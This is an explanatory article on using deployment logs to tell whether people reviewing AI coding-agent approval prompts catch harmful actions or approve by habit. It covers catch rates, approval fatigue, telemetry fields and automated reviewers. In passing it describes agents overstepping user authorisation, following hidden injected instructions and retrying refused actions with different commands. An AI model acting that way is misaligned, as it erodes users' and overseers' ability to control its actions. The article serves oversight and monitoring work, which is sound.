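# How to tell from deployment logs whether people review AI agent actions or just approve them

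## What approval prompts are for and what makes one a rubber stamp

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps. It plans a step, acts on a computer system, observes the result and starts again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which does the planning, from the harness, the surrounding software that turns the model's output into real actions. Developers can also place checkpoints for human approval in the harness. An approval prompt is a checkpoint where a person is asked to allow or refuse one agent action before it runs.

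Approval prompts let users veto a faulty action before the agent takes it. An agent can delete the wrong files, send private code to a public site or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and some of these actions can't be undone. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15. They argue that only the user can decide whether an action serves the user's goals, because an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves most of the relevant context unstated. Even if users know that context, they may not apply it at each prompt, and the same paper describes people who have become "OK-button machines".

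A rubber stamp is an approval given without enough attention to notice a harmful request. At the moment of the click, it can look the same as a careful approval, because in both cases the person presses Yes and the action runs.

### One prompt from proposal to log entry

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents both the prompt and the log entry. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug, and the model outputs the command `npm test`, which runs a project's automated tests. Before running the command, Claude Code compares it with the saved rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then rules that allow, and applies the first match. It also runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, such as those that list files or search text. `npm test` is not in that set, so if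 no rule covers it and the session is in manual mode, Claude Code stops and displays a prompt.

The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and up to four answers. "Yes" runs the command once. "No" blocks it. If the developer types a reason, the agent receives it and continues working; otherwise, the agent usually stops. A third answer runs the command and switches to auto mode, in which an automated check takes over most of the reviewing. The fourth, "Yes, and don't ask again", also saves an allow-rule, a setting that approves a class of future actions in advance. Here the rule would cover every later command that starts with `npm test`, in any future session in the same code repository.

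The software then logs the answer. Anthropic's monitoring documentation describes an event that records the tool's name, the decision (accept or reject) and the source of the decision, such as a one-time yes, a yes that saved a rule, or a no. If the developer saved a rule allowing `npm test`, the next `npm test` produces no prompt, and the log attributes the acceptance to configuration.

Allow-rules, permission modes and automated checks can all approve actions automatically, which means the actions run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists a mode that accepts file edits without asking and one that skips nearly all prompts. Auto mode uses an automated check, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026. The software resumes asking the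 user after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A log from an auto mode deployment still contains many actions that no person saw, and the rates in the next part count only actions for which a person saw a prompt.

### The two-by-two table

A harmful request is a prompt for an action that an informed, attentive user would refuse because of the harm it could do. Developers also press No on safe commands when they want the agent to do something else. These refusals don't count, because they steer the agent rather than prevent harm.

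Whether a command is harmful often depends on facts that its text doesn't show. Anthropic gives the example of a push, which uploads code to a repository. Pushing code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one is a leak. A reviewer who knows the destination can tell the two apart, though the command alone may not show where the code is going.

Every approval prompt is for an action that is either harmful or harmless, and the person either refuses or approves it, which gives four possible outcomes. Dismissing a prompt without answering counts as a refusal here.

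| | Person refuses | Person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | *a*: the veto works | *b*: the harmful action runs |
| Harmless request | *c*: the veto interrupts useful work | *d*: useful work goes ahead |

With *N* as the total number of prompts, four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate, the share of all approval prompts that are harmful requests, is (*a* + *b*) / *N*.
- The catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, is *a* / (*a* + *b*).
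- The false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, is *c* / (*c* + *d*).
- The approval rate, the share of prompts that end in approval, is (*b* + *d*) / *N*.

The approval rate depends on the other three:

approval rate = 1 − [base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-refusal rate]

When harmful requests are rare, the second product dominates the bracket. The approval rate then mostly reflects how people treat harmless requests.

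The table counts each harmful request once, no matter how much damage it would do. A reviewer who refuses nine small mistakes and approves the deletion of a production database has a catch rate of 90%. Anyone using the table for a serious decision should therefore fill in a separate one for the most damaging actions.

### Protective approval and the consent ritual

Consider two reviewers who each answer 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The figures are invented for illustration.

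| | Harmful, refused | Harmful, approved | Harmless, refused | Harmless, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90 | 10 | 210 | 9,690 |
| Reviewer B | 3 | 97 | 297 | 9,603 |

Reviewer A has a catch rate of 90% and a false-refusal rate of about 2%. This is protective approval, in which the reviewer refuses harmful requests far more often than harmless ones and so reduces harm. Reviewer B refuses 3% of both kinds. All 100 harmful actions would have run without a prompt, and 97 still run with Reviewer B. An approval step that records a person's agreement but hardly changes which actions run is a consent ritual.

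Both definitions depend on what happens to the actions, partly because a log records answers and times but not thoughts, and partly because how closely a reviewer reads does not determine how much protection the review provides. A reviewer may read every word of a command and approve it anyway because nothing on the screen shows that it will publish a password. That reviewer is not rubber-stamping, but for such commands the prompt is still a consent ritual. Another reviewer may approve hundreds of test runs unread and still stop to check anything that deletes data, which protects against deletion but not against leaks. A team can therefore have protective approval for one class of action and a consent ritual for another.

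A high catch rate alone does not make approval protective, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every harmful request but leaves the agent unable to do anything that needs permission. After a refusal, the agent may also try the same thing with a different command, so a count of refusals can overstate how much harm the reviewer prevented.

### Where responsibility goes when the prompt fails

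An approval prompt can change who is responsible for the result even when it fails to prevent harm. Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." After an incident, an investigator can see in the log that a user accepted the action and when, but not whether the user studied the command or hit Enter while reading email.

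Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems, along with the press coverage that followed, and named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an action they had limited control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the human in an automated system may absorb the moral and legal penalties when the whole system fails (University of Miami School of Law, *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*).

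Her cases predate coding agents, so applying the idea to approval prompts is an inference, and it fits some prompts better than others. The user of a coding agent can reject an action, so if the prompt displays a plainly destructive command and the user approves it, holding the user responsible seems fair enough. The crumple zone criticism is strongest where even a careful person would have missed the danger. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think this describes much of current practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they write that developers and policymakers urge users to review, audit and double-check, while the tools for doing so effectively are almost absent.

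### Why attention fails

Habituation means that people respond less to a prompt because they have seen it many times. If one request in a hundred is harmful, approving is correct ninety-nine times, and each uneventful approval strengthens the habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the stage at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Mitchell and colleagues explain it through dual-process theory, the view in psychology that people reason either quickly and by habit or slowly and deliberately. Routine decisions encourage quick reasoning, and people do not easily switch during a task. The most direct evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer their sessions ran. Long sessions also tire people, so the decline cannot be attributed to habituation alone.

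Automation bias means trusting a machine's proposal over one's own check. Mitchell and colleagues pair it with anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. An approval prompt shows the user a finished command, with a description written by the model, and the user only has to decide whether to object. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. Some of this trust is reasonable, because an agent that is nearly always right needs less checking than one that often errs. It becomes a bias when the user skips a check that would have exposed a mistake.

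Workload can prevent careful review even when the reviewer is neither habituated to prompts nor too trusting. Wang and colleagues estimate that one task, such as restructuring a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's other work. To judge a request well, the developer has to remember the agent's plan, what it has already changed and what state the system is in. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate this information faster than people can review it. The effect of workload should increase with the number of prompts per hour and the difficulty of the developer's other work, whereas habituation should increase with the number of prompts the developer has already seen. Recording these measures can help separate the two effects.

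Some prompts don't show what the action will do, so reading them more closely would not help. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file defines as its tests, so the same command is safe in one folder and could erase files in another. Claude Code's documentation describes subtler cases. For instance, running the version-control program git in a new directory can execute small programs stored there, called hooks, so Claude Code asks before it combines a change of directory with a git command. A user who does not know about hooks will see two ordinary commands and approve them. To fix this, the prompt would have to show what the action does, or the software would have to block the action.

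### Why the logs cannot fill the table

Claude Code's log event has a field for the decision and a field for its source. It includes the text of the command only if an administrator has switched that option on, and Anthropic's documentation lists no field for whether the action was harmful. A log therefore shows how many actions were refused and approved, but not how many of each were harmful. Reviewers A and B above both refuse 300 actions and approve 9,700, close to the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, but one stops 90 harmful actions and the other stops 3. The log gives the approval rate but none of the three quantities on the right-hand side of its formula.

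Labelling the requests afterwards is of limited help because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that a person or a program sorts the same 10,000 prompts, recognises all 100 harmful ones and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. The harmful row would then contain 198 harmless requests alongside the 100 harmful ones. A catch rate calculated from those labels would mostly reflect how reviewers treat ordinary commands that look alarming. The person doing the labelling may also not know what the user knew at the time, such as whether a repository was public.

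Other measurements can supply some of the missing information. A test prompt is an inserted prompt with a known right answer, whose action can never run. Test prompts measure the catch rate, at least for the kinds of danger the tester chose, because the tester knows which row each request belongs in. Sorting real requests by risk gives approximate rows, with the labelling errors just described. Tracing damage back to the approvals that allowed it finds some of the harmful actions in cell *b*, but only those whose effects somebody noticed. Approval latency, the time a person takes to answer a prompt after it appears, doesn't fill any cell, but it can identify approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the request. Counts of automatic approvals show how much of the agent's activity the table leaves out.

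## What to record for each approval decision

To calculate any of these measures, a team needs a table with one row for each action the agent proposed. This includes refused actions, even though they never ran, and actions that ran without a prompt, so that the team can separate them from the ones a person saw. Claude Code, Cowork, Codex and Cline can all export some of the columns through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and performance data to a monitoring system. The team has to build the remaining columns itself.

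### What current tools export

Besides the tool, the decision and its source, Claude Code's decision event contains the time, the session and an identifier for the call. Anthropic gives the source these meanings in an interactive session:

| Source | What happened | Did a person see a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | A rule, the permission mode, an earlier grant for the session or a built-in exemption settled it | No |
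| `hook` | A script that the team attached to Claude Code returned the decision | Not in Claude Code, though the script may have asked someone elsewhere |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes", once or for the rest of the session | Yes |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes" and saved an allow-rule | Yes |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Yes |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | Yes |

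The value `config` can mean that a saved allow-rule applied or that the agent was in a mode that skips most prompts, among other things, and the event doesn't indicate which. To tell these two apart, a team should also collect the event that Claude Code emits when the permission mode changes, which contains the old and new modes. Claude Code also logs `config` when the prompt fails, for example because the program meant to answer it returned an invalid result. Before version 2.1.216 it logged these failures as `user_reject`, so a chart that spans the upgrade can show refusals falling when nobody's behaviour has changed.

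Cowork, Anthropic's agent for tasks in its desktop app, emits a similar event, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the same six sources for it. From version 3.1623.0 of the desktop app, the event also includes the permission mode and, if auto mode's automated check decided the call, the check's verdict and the category behind it. Anthropic lists the possible verdicts as `allow`, `block`, `no_verdict` and `unavailable`. Cowork denies the action if the check can't run or gives no usable answer, so some denials result from a failed network request rather than a judgment about risk. All of these verdicts have the source `config`, so they aren't counted as human refusals.

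Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, logs a comparable event. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it records approval or denial and whether the decision came from configuration or from the user. Another event, at the start of each conversation, records the approval policy and the limits on the agent's access to files and networks. Codex can also send eligible prompts to an automated reviewer instead of the user. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) describes a code change that gives those decisions their own source, `automated_reviewer`. Logs from versions that predate this March 2026 change may mix the automated reviewer's decisions with others.

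Cline is a coding agent that runs in code editors and on the command line. Its *OpenTelemetry Events Reference* describes an event for each tool use, with a true-or-false field for automatic approval. It also describes separate events for accepted and rejected file edits, but no dedicated event for a refused command. From the documented events alone, a team can calculate an approval rate for file edits but not for commands. A sample query in the reference, titled "Tool approval rates", divides automatically approved tool uses by all tool uses, which gives the share of actions that ran without a prompt. That share rises when people answer fewer prompts, regardless of how they answer them.

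### Counting only the actions a person saw

Suppose 1,000 actions ran in a month, 800 because a rule allowed them and 200 because a person approved a prompt. People refused another 10 prompts. The approval rate is 200 out of 210, or about 95%. Dividing all actions that ran by all actions proposed gives 1,000 out of 1,010, or 99%, which makes refusals look almost five times rarer than they are.

The mistaken mixed rate can also change when reviewers' behavior stays the same. If the team adds more rules and the number of automatic approvals doubles to 1,600, the mixed rate rises to 99.4%, even though people still refuse 10 of the 210 prompts they see. For interactive Claude Code sessions, the correct rate is the number of decisions from the two accepting user sources divided by the total from all four user sources.

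This filter fails when Claude Code runs without a user at the keyboard, either with its `-p` option or through the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software. Anthropic notes that in those sessions, an action that matches a rule saved at an earlier prompt gets the source `user_permanent` again, as though the user had just answered. Later matches to a one-session grant get `user_temporary` again. Cowork tasks follow the same convention. If 300 of the 800 automatic approvals in the example came from such rules and grants, the log would contain 500 approvals attributed to users, and the approval rate would appear to be 98% (500 out of 510). Refusals are also affected, because calls that match a deny rule in the user's personal settings appear as `user_reject`. To separate real answers from repeated ones, the team needs evidence that the software displayed a prompt.

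Claude Code also exports a running count of decisions on file edits, but it leaves out shell commands. The count can include decisions whose source is `config` or `hook` rather than a person, so dividing acceptances by the total again mixes automatic approvals with human ones.

### Columns to add

None of the four products exports everything that the later measurements require. A team usually has to add these columns:

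| Column | Possible source | Measurement it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Time of display | Trace data, or a script that runs when a call needs a decision | Approval latency, and a check that a prompt appeared |
| Exact text shown | The approval interface | Whether an attentive person could have noticed the danger |
| Risk label, set before the answer | Fixed rules or an automated check | Refusal rates at each level of risk |
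| Number of earlier prompts in the session | A count of earlier rows | Habituation |
| Edits to the request | A comparison of the proposed and executed versions | Harm prevented by changing an action instead of refusing it |
| Later reversal | Version control or restored checkpoints | Approvals that somebody later undid |

A team that inserts test prompts also has to mark them, or they will distort the ordinary approval rate.

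The timestamp on a decision event records when the decision happened, so measuring how long the decision took also requires the time the request was displayed. Claude Code's tracing, a beta feature that is off by default, times each step of a task, and Anthropic says it records the wait for a permission decision separately. Another option is a script attached to Claude Code's `PermissionRequest` event, which fires when a tool call needs a permission decision. The script can save the time and the proposed action. The team then has to match the saved record to the decision event, either by the call's identifier, if the script receives it, or by session, tool and arguments.

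Old logs may contain neither record. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses traces of coding agents, had this problem with Codex data that no longer included approval events. It subtracts the command's running time from the time between the model's call and the recorded output. If the command ran for 4 of 12 seconds, the remaining 8 seconds are an upper limit on the wait for approval, because they also include starting the shell and scheduling. A limit as short as half a second would rule out careful reading, but a limit of 8 seconds would not show that anyone read the request.

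Each action needs a risk label before the person approves or refuses it. Someone who labels a command afterwards may know that the user refused it and rate it as more dangerous for that reason. People would then seem to refuse riskier actions more often, even if they weren't considering risk. ai-tool-guard, an open-source project that checks agents' tool calls against rules, gives a workable format in its *Decision Records*. Each record holds a risk level from low to critical, the rules that matched and a written reason. The log should also include the version of the rules, since a rule change can move actions from one risk level to another.

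Some labels already exist. OpenAI states that Codex always requires approval for a call to an app or external tool that is labeled destructive. That label is easy to record, but it depends on the tool's developer having declared the danger, and it doesn't cover an ordinary upload to the wrong place. The verdicts in Cowork's log cover only the actions that the automated check decided, but calculating a catch rate for people requires labels on the actions that people decided.

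Claude Code's event numbers are a poor basis for counting earlier prompts. Claude Code numbers events by running process rather than by session, so a resumed session can repeat numbers it has already used. Anthropic advises sorting a session's events by timestamp and using the number only to break ties. Session counts can also mislead, because the `/clear` command starts a fresh conversation with a new session identifier. A developer who clears the conversation after 60 prompts would seem to start again at zero. It is safer to store the session count along with the number of prompts the same person answered in the past hour and the past day.

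Each row should keep both the action the agent requested and the version the reviewer approved, because a reviewer can reject a request by editing it. Suppose a reviewer changes the destination of a push from a public repository to a private one and then approves it. The log shows an approval, although the reviewer has stopped a leak. With both versions, analysts can count the original request as refused. Claude Code logs the tool's arguments on both the decision event and the result event if an administrator enables that option, and the two can differ when the permission decision rewrites the request. ai-tool-guard records edits directly, in a field that marks an approval as patched.

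Reversals are harder to trace. With the same option on, recent versions of Claude Code log the identifier of each commit (a saved set of code changes), so a team can look for approved commits that somebody later reverted. Cline emits an event when a user restores a checkpoint. A team should investigate either signal before counting it as harm, since people also undo harmless work they no longer want. A data leak may leave no reversal, because leaked data can't be recalled.

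### What the person could see

Approving a dangerous action is weak evidence of inattention if the prompt didn't show the danger, so the log needs to include the text the reviewer saw as well as the command that ran. Wang and colleagues also compared what approval interfaces display, using public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material. ChatGPT Actions and Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked for permission with almost no context by default. Claude Code and most of the add-on tools in the survey showed the raw command. Gemini CLI explained the risk when the agent asked for wider permissions. For file edits, Claude Code showed a diff, which marks each line that would change, while GitHub Copilot's agent mode showed an expandable summary.

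The survey concludes that most production prompts put a raw command on a single line, and that the most informative displays appear with file edits and whole plans, not with the single commands that make up most daily use. It coded products and did not count prompts, so "most" is a judgement about common designs. Its categories are also coarse. For example, Claude Code counts as showing a raw command, although the model's description beside it may help the user or wrongly reassure them.

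With argument logging on, Claude Code's decision event includes both the command and that description, which are close to the displayed text but not identical. If a narrow window hid the end of a long command, the log would contain words the user never saw. The log may also hold only part of a file edit that the user saw in full, because Claude Code cuts individual arguments at 512 characters on the result event. Saving the prompt as displayed, with any warning and the answer options, avoids both problems.

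The saved text is most useful after something goes wrong. When a team finds that somebody approved a harmful action, it can show several colleagues the same text, mixed with ordinary requests, without telling them the outcome. If they approve it too, the prompt probably didn't contain enough information. If most of them refuse it, it's more likely that the original reviewer made a mistake.

### Missing, sampled and redacted events

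An empty log can mean that an agent did nothing or that nobody collected its events. Exporting is optional in all four products, and unattended runs need a separate check. Anthropic states that the Agent SDK emits the same data as the command-line tool, apart from the differences in source labels described above. For Codex, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that as of version 0.125.0 the non-interactive `codex exec` mode produced logs but no metrics, and that Codex produced no telemetry when it ran as a server for other agents. The post is a useful starting point, but its comparison table wrongly lists Claude Code as having no audit of tool decisions. Teams should confirm these gaps in the documentation for their version and then test them with a known action.

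Settings can also create gaps in the logs. A settings file on a developer's laptop doesn't configure Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, and the monitoring settings for Cowork don't cover coding sessions in the same desktop app. A developer can also turn off log export unless an administrator locks that setting.

Comparing decision events with result events can reveal some lost events. Claude Code emits a result event only after a tool has run, so the earlier example should produce 1,010 decisions and 1,000 results. Every result should share its call identifier with an accepted decision. A result without a matching decision means an event went missing, but an accepted decision without a result is less conclusive, because the tool may have stopped before it finished.

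Sampling, which keeps only a fraction of events to save storage, is especially damaging here. Random sampling at 10% leaves the expected approval rate unchanged, but it would keep an average of one of the ten refusals in the example, and about a third of the time it would keep none. If the sampler picks events independently, it will also keep both the decision and the result for only 1% of the actions that ran. The blog post on Codex recommends sampling routine data at 10% while keeping every tool decision. Any event that the table joins to a decision should also be kept. A sampler that favours slow requests would make reviewers look more deliberate than they are.

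By default, the products leave out most of the content needed to label an action's risk. Claude Code omits command arguments, and its decision event records every tool on a user-configured external server as `mcp_tool`, so reading a calendar and sending an email could produce identical rows. Current versions of Cowork send only metadata unless an administrator chooses otherwise, although some older versions sent content. Cline replaces each command with a hash, a fixed code that lets a team count repetitions of the same command but not read it to judge its risk.

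It is better to run the labelling rules on the user's machine, before redaction, and export the label with a hash of the command than to record everything. Recording everything would solve the labelling problem, but it would also create a new store of passwords, customer data and private code. The full text can stay in a restricted store for a short period so that incidents can be investigated. Audit logs that nobody can alter shouldn't hold the full text, because a password recorded there can't be removed.

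### The privacy of reviewers

Approval logs also contain information about the people who answer the prompts. When Cowork runs on an organisation's Anthropic account, it attaches the user's email address and the paths of any folders the user has connected to every event. Anthropic notes that the setting for limiting content does not affect the email address or folder paths, and advises administrators to filter or redact them in their own monitoring systems. Once the team adds display times and a count of earlier prompts, the table tracks a named worker's attention minute by minute.

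An employer could use such a table to rank staff, and workers who suspect this might wait a few seconds before pressing Yes, or refuse a harmless request now and then, to look careful. The measurements would then reflect how workers respond to surveillance instead of how they review the agent's actions.

Measuring habituation requires following one person over time, so the logs need some way to tell reviewers apart. A random code can replace the email address, provided that someone outside the workers' line of management keeps the key linking codes to names. Codes give weak protection in a team of four, where working hours and project names can identify each person, so small teams should report only combined figures. Shared accounts can make it impossible to tell who acted. In Claude Tag, which lets people call on Claude from a chat channel, the agent works under the organisation's shared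 identity, and Anthropic warns against relying on the user fields to identify who made the request.

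## What a high approval rate shows and what it does not

In March 2026, Anthropic's post on how auto mode works reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, when Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most plans, it put the rate at 97%. It also reported that users refuse 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic says the high approval rate for permission prompts "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively", but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

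Anthropic published these figures while promoting the automated check that replaces the prompts, so it had a reason to choose figures that make manual review look weak. The August post names companies that have adopted auto mode and reports that its users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Neither post explains how many prompts it counted, over what period, or whether a dismissed prompt counted as a refusal. These gaps don't show that the figures are wrong, and in March Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. But the approval rate is not enough to support the claim about reflexes. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a planted dangerous command, is much more direct evidence.

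Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter article, goes further than Anthropic and treats the 93% figure as an admission that human approval isn't working as designed. When the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, refusals fell from seven in a hundred to three. Users may have become less careful, but refusals would also fall if the model proposed fewer mistaken commands, or if the people who refused most often switched to auto mode and stopped answering prompts.

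### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

The approval-rate formula given with the two-by-two table comes from counting refusals. Out of *N* prompts, the reviewer refuses *N* × base rate × catch rate harmful requests and *N* × (1 − base rate) × false-refusal rate harmless ones. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the refusal rate, and everything else is an approval:

approval rate = 1 − [base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-refusal rate]

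Suppose 20 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. One reviewer is careful, and the other refuses 3% of prompts at random. The numbers are invented, and the counts for the random reviewer are averages.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |
| False-refusal rate | 2.8% | 3% |
| Harmful requests refused | 18 | 0.6 |
| Harmful actions that run | 2 | 19.4 |
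| Harmless requests refused | 279 | 299 |
| Approval rate | 97.03% | 97.00% |

The approval rates of these two reviewers are too close to tell them apart, even though one approves about ten times as many harmful actions as the other. Because only 0.2% of actions are harmful, raising the catch rate from 0% to 100% would lower the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas raising the false-refusal rate by one percentage point would lower it by almost one point.

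Most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the default permissions, users must approve every file write and shell command, however ordinary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is only a rough guide to how often requests are harmful, because an email the user wanted to send is irreversible but harmless, and API traffic differs from Claude Code prompts. If 0.8% of prompts were harmful, a reviewer who refused exactly those would approve 99.2%. An approval rate of 97% would then mean that users were refusing more often than safety required.

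Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out, the share of people who test positive depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it and how often it wrongly flags healthy people. If researchers know the last two, they can solve for the first. A team that had measured its reviewers' catch and false-refusal rates could do the same:

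base rate = (refusal rate − false-refusal rate) / (catch rate − false-refusal rate)

For the careful reviewer, this gives (2.97% − 2.8%) / (90% − 2.8%), or 0.2%, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the team measured the false-refusal rate as 2.9% instead of 2.8%, the result would drop below 0.1%. The random reviewer refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, so the formula divides zero by zero and can't be used to estimate how many requests were harmful.

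### Reviewers whose catch rates are known

The same people can have a much higher approval rate when fewer of the requests they review are harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. Each volunteer judged six harmful requests, which violated the user's instructions, and six harmless ones. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the harmful requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones, or 73% overall. If they had approved each kind at the same rate but only 1% of the requests had been harmful, their overall approval rate would have been 91%.

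Another 20 volunteers used an interface that quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the pending action and the steps before it. They approved 24.2% of the harmful requests and 85.8% of the harmless ones. If 1% of requests were harmful, their overall approval rate would be 85%, about six points lower than with the conventional prompt. Little of that drop reflects better protection, because only 0.3 points come from refusing more harmful requests and the rest come from refusing more harmless ones. These projections assume that people would catch the same share of harmful requests when such requests are rare. That is probably too generous, since half the requests in the study were harmful, which gave volunteers reason to stay alert.

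A reviewer can also approve nearly everything and still stop most dangerous actions. OpenAI's Codex has an automated reviewer that judges requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped the user's request and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used hidden instructions. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the approval figure comes from requests that users had already approved, which probably included few harmful ones. The paper also gives a rate of 99.93%, but that counts actions inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never saw.

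Anthropic found a similar pattern when it evaluated auto mode. The check blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and it blocked 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. An automated check doesn't get bored, so these results don't show whether people pay attention. They do show that a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reviewing, because by that reasoning the checks that the companies offer as a remedy would look worse than the users they replace.

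### The limit that the refusal rate sets

The approval rate does support one firm conclusion if the team knows something about the base rate. Harmful requests that the reviewer refuses are only part of all refusals, so base rate × catch rate can't be larger than the refusal rate. Dividing by the base rate gives:

catch rate ≤ refusal rate / base rate

If users refuse 3% of prompts and 10% of prompts are harmful, they catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. In 10,000 prompts, 1,000 would be harmful and only 300 would be refused, so at least 700 harmful actions would run. The true catch rate could be much lower, because some of the refused requests will have been harmless. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful, and volunteers who saw the conventional prompt refused 27% of all requests. They could have caught at most 53% of the harmful ones, and they actually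 caught 45%.

The limit is useful only when harmful requests are more common than refusals. With 3% refusals and a base rate of 0.2%, the limit is 1,500%, which rules out nothing. A base rate above 3% is unlikely in ordinary coding but plausible during an attack, when hidden instructions may push an agent to make one harmful request after another. The team doesn't need an exact base rate. If it can show that at least 10% of prompts in some period were harmful, and people refused 3% of prompts in that period, the limit is 30% or lower.

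In practice, the approval rate sets no similar minimum on how many harmful requests reviewers caught. It would do so only if harmful requests outnumbered approvals, so at a 97% approval rate, more than 97% of requests would have to be harmful. A high approval rate can therefore sometimes prove that review is failing, but not that it is working.

### Why users refuse plans more often than commands

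A plan is a written outline of the work that Claude Code presents before it starts. Users refuse 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. This also fits Anthropic's explanation, because people see plans far less often than permission prompts and have less chance to form a habit of approving them. But plans differ from commands in other ways that could explain why users refuse plans more often.

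A plan contains many choices, such as which files to change, which library to use and what to leave alone. If a user objects to 3% of individual choices and a plan contains 16 independent ones, the user would object to something in 1 − 0.97¹⁶ of plans, or about 39%. Real choices aren't independent, and nobody has counted how many a typical plan contains, but the calculation shows that a user who is equally demanding about plans and commands could produce both of Anthropic's figures.

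Plans are also easier to judge than commands, because they describe the intended work in ordinary language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 31 of the 290 user reports it analyses as cases of uninformative approval, in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't show what code it will run. The same is true of `npm test`. A user who approves such a command and rejects a badly designed plan may have read both with the same care.

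People refuse plans for different reasons, too. Rejecting a plan is an easy and normal way to ask for changes before the agent has done any work. The 39% rejection rate is close to how often developers criticise agents' work in general. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. A language model classified the turns, and developers who publish their sessions may not be typical. Still, 39% seems to be an ordinary amount of disagreement about how to do a task. The 3% is unusual, but many routine requests would explain it as easily as inattention would.

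A user who refuses a plan over its choice of library might still miss a command that leaks a password. A fairer comparison would count only refusals that prevented harm, and use plans and commands in which the danger was equally visible. Anthropic's figures don't separate refusals this way. Users may also switch to plan mode because they want to check the agent's approach, so the people who see the most plans may be more careful than average.

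### Breaking the rate down by user and by reason

An overall approval rate can combine users who behave very differently. If 100 users each answer 100 prompts and refuse 300 in total, each user might refuse three, or ten users might refuse 30 each while the other 90 refuse none. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, but in the second, users who never refuse answer 90% of the prompts. A table of refusal rates per user would show the difference.

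Survey answers suggest that reviewers do vary this much. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee described no longer caring once the requests seemed familiar. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true share of inattentive reviewers may be higher.

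Comparing users' approval rates is fair only if they see similar prompts, and differences in permission modes and saved rules can change which prompts they see. If a developer answers 100 prompts, 80 of them for running tests, and refuses three of the other 20, the approval rate is 97%. If the developer then saves an allow-rule for the tests, the next month's prompts might be only the other 20. Refusing three of them gives an approval rate of 85%, although the developer's judgment hasn't changed. A team can instead compare users on one class of action that few people have allowed in advance, such as deleting files.

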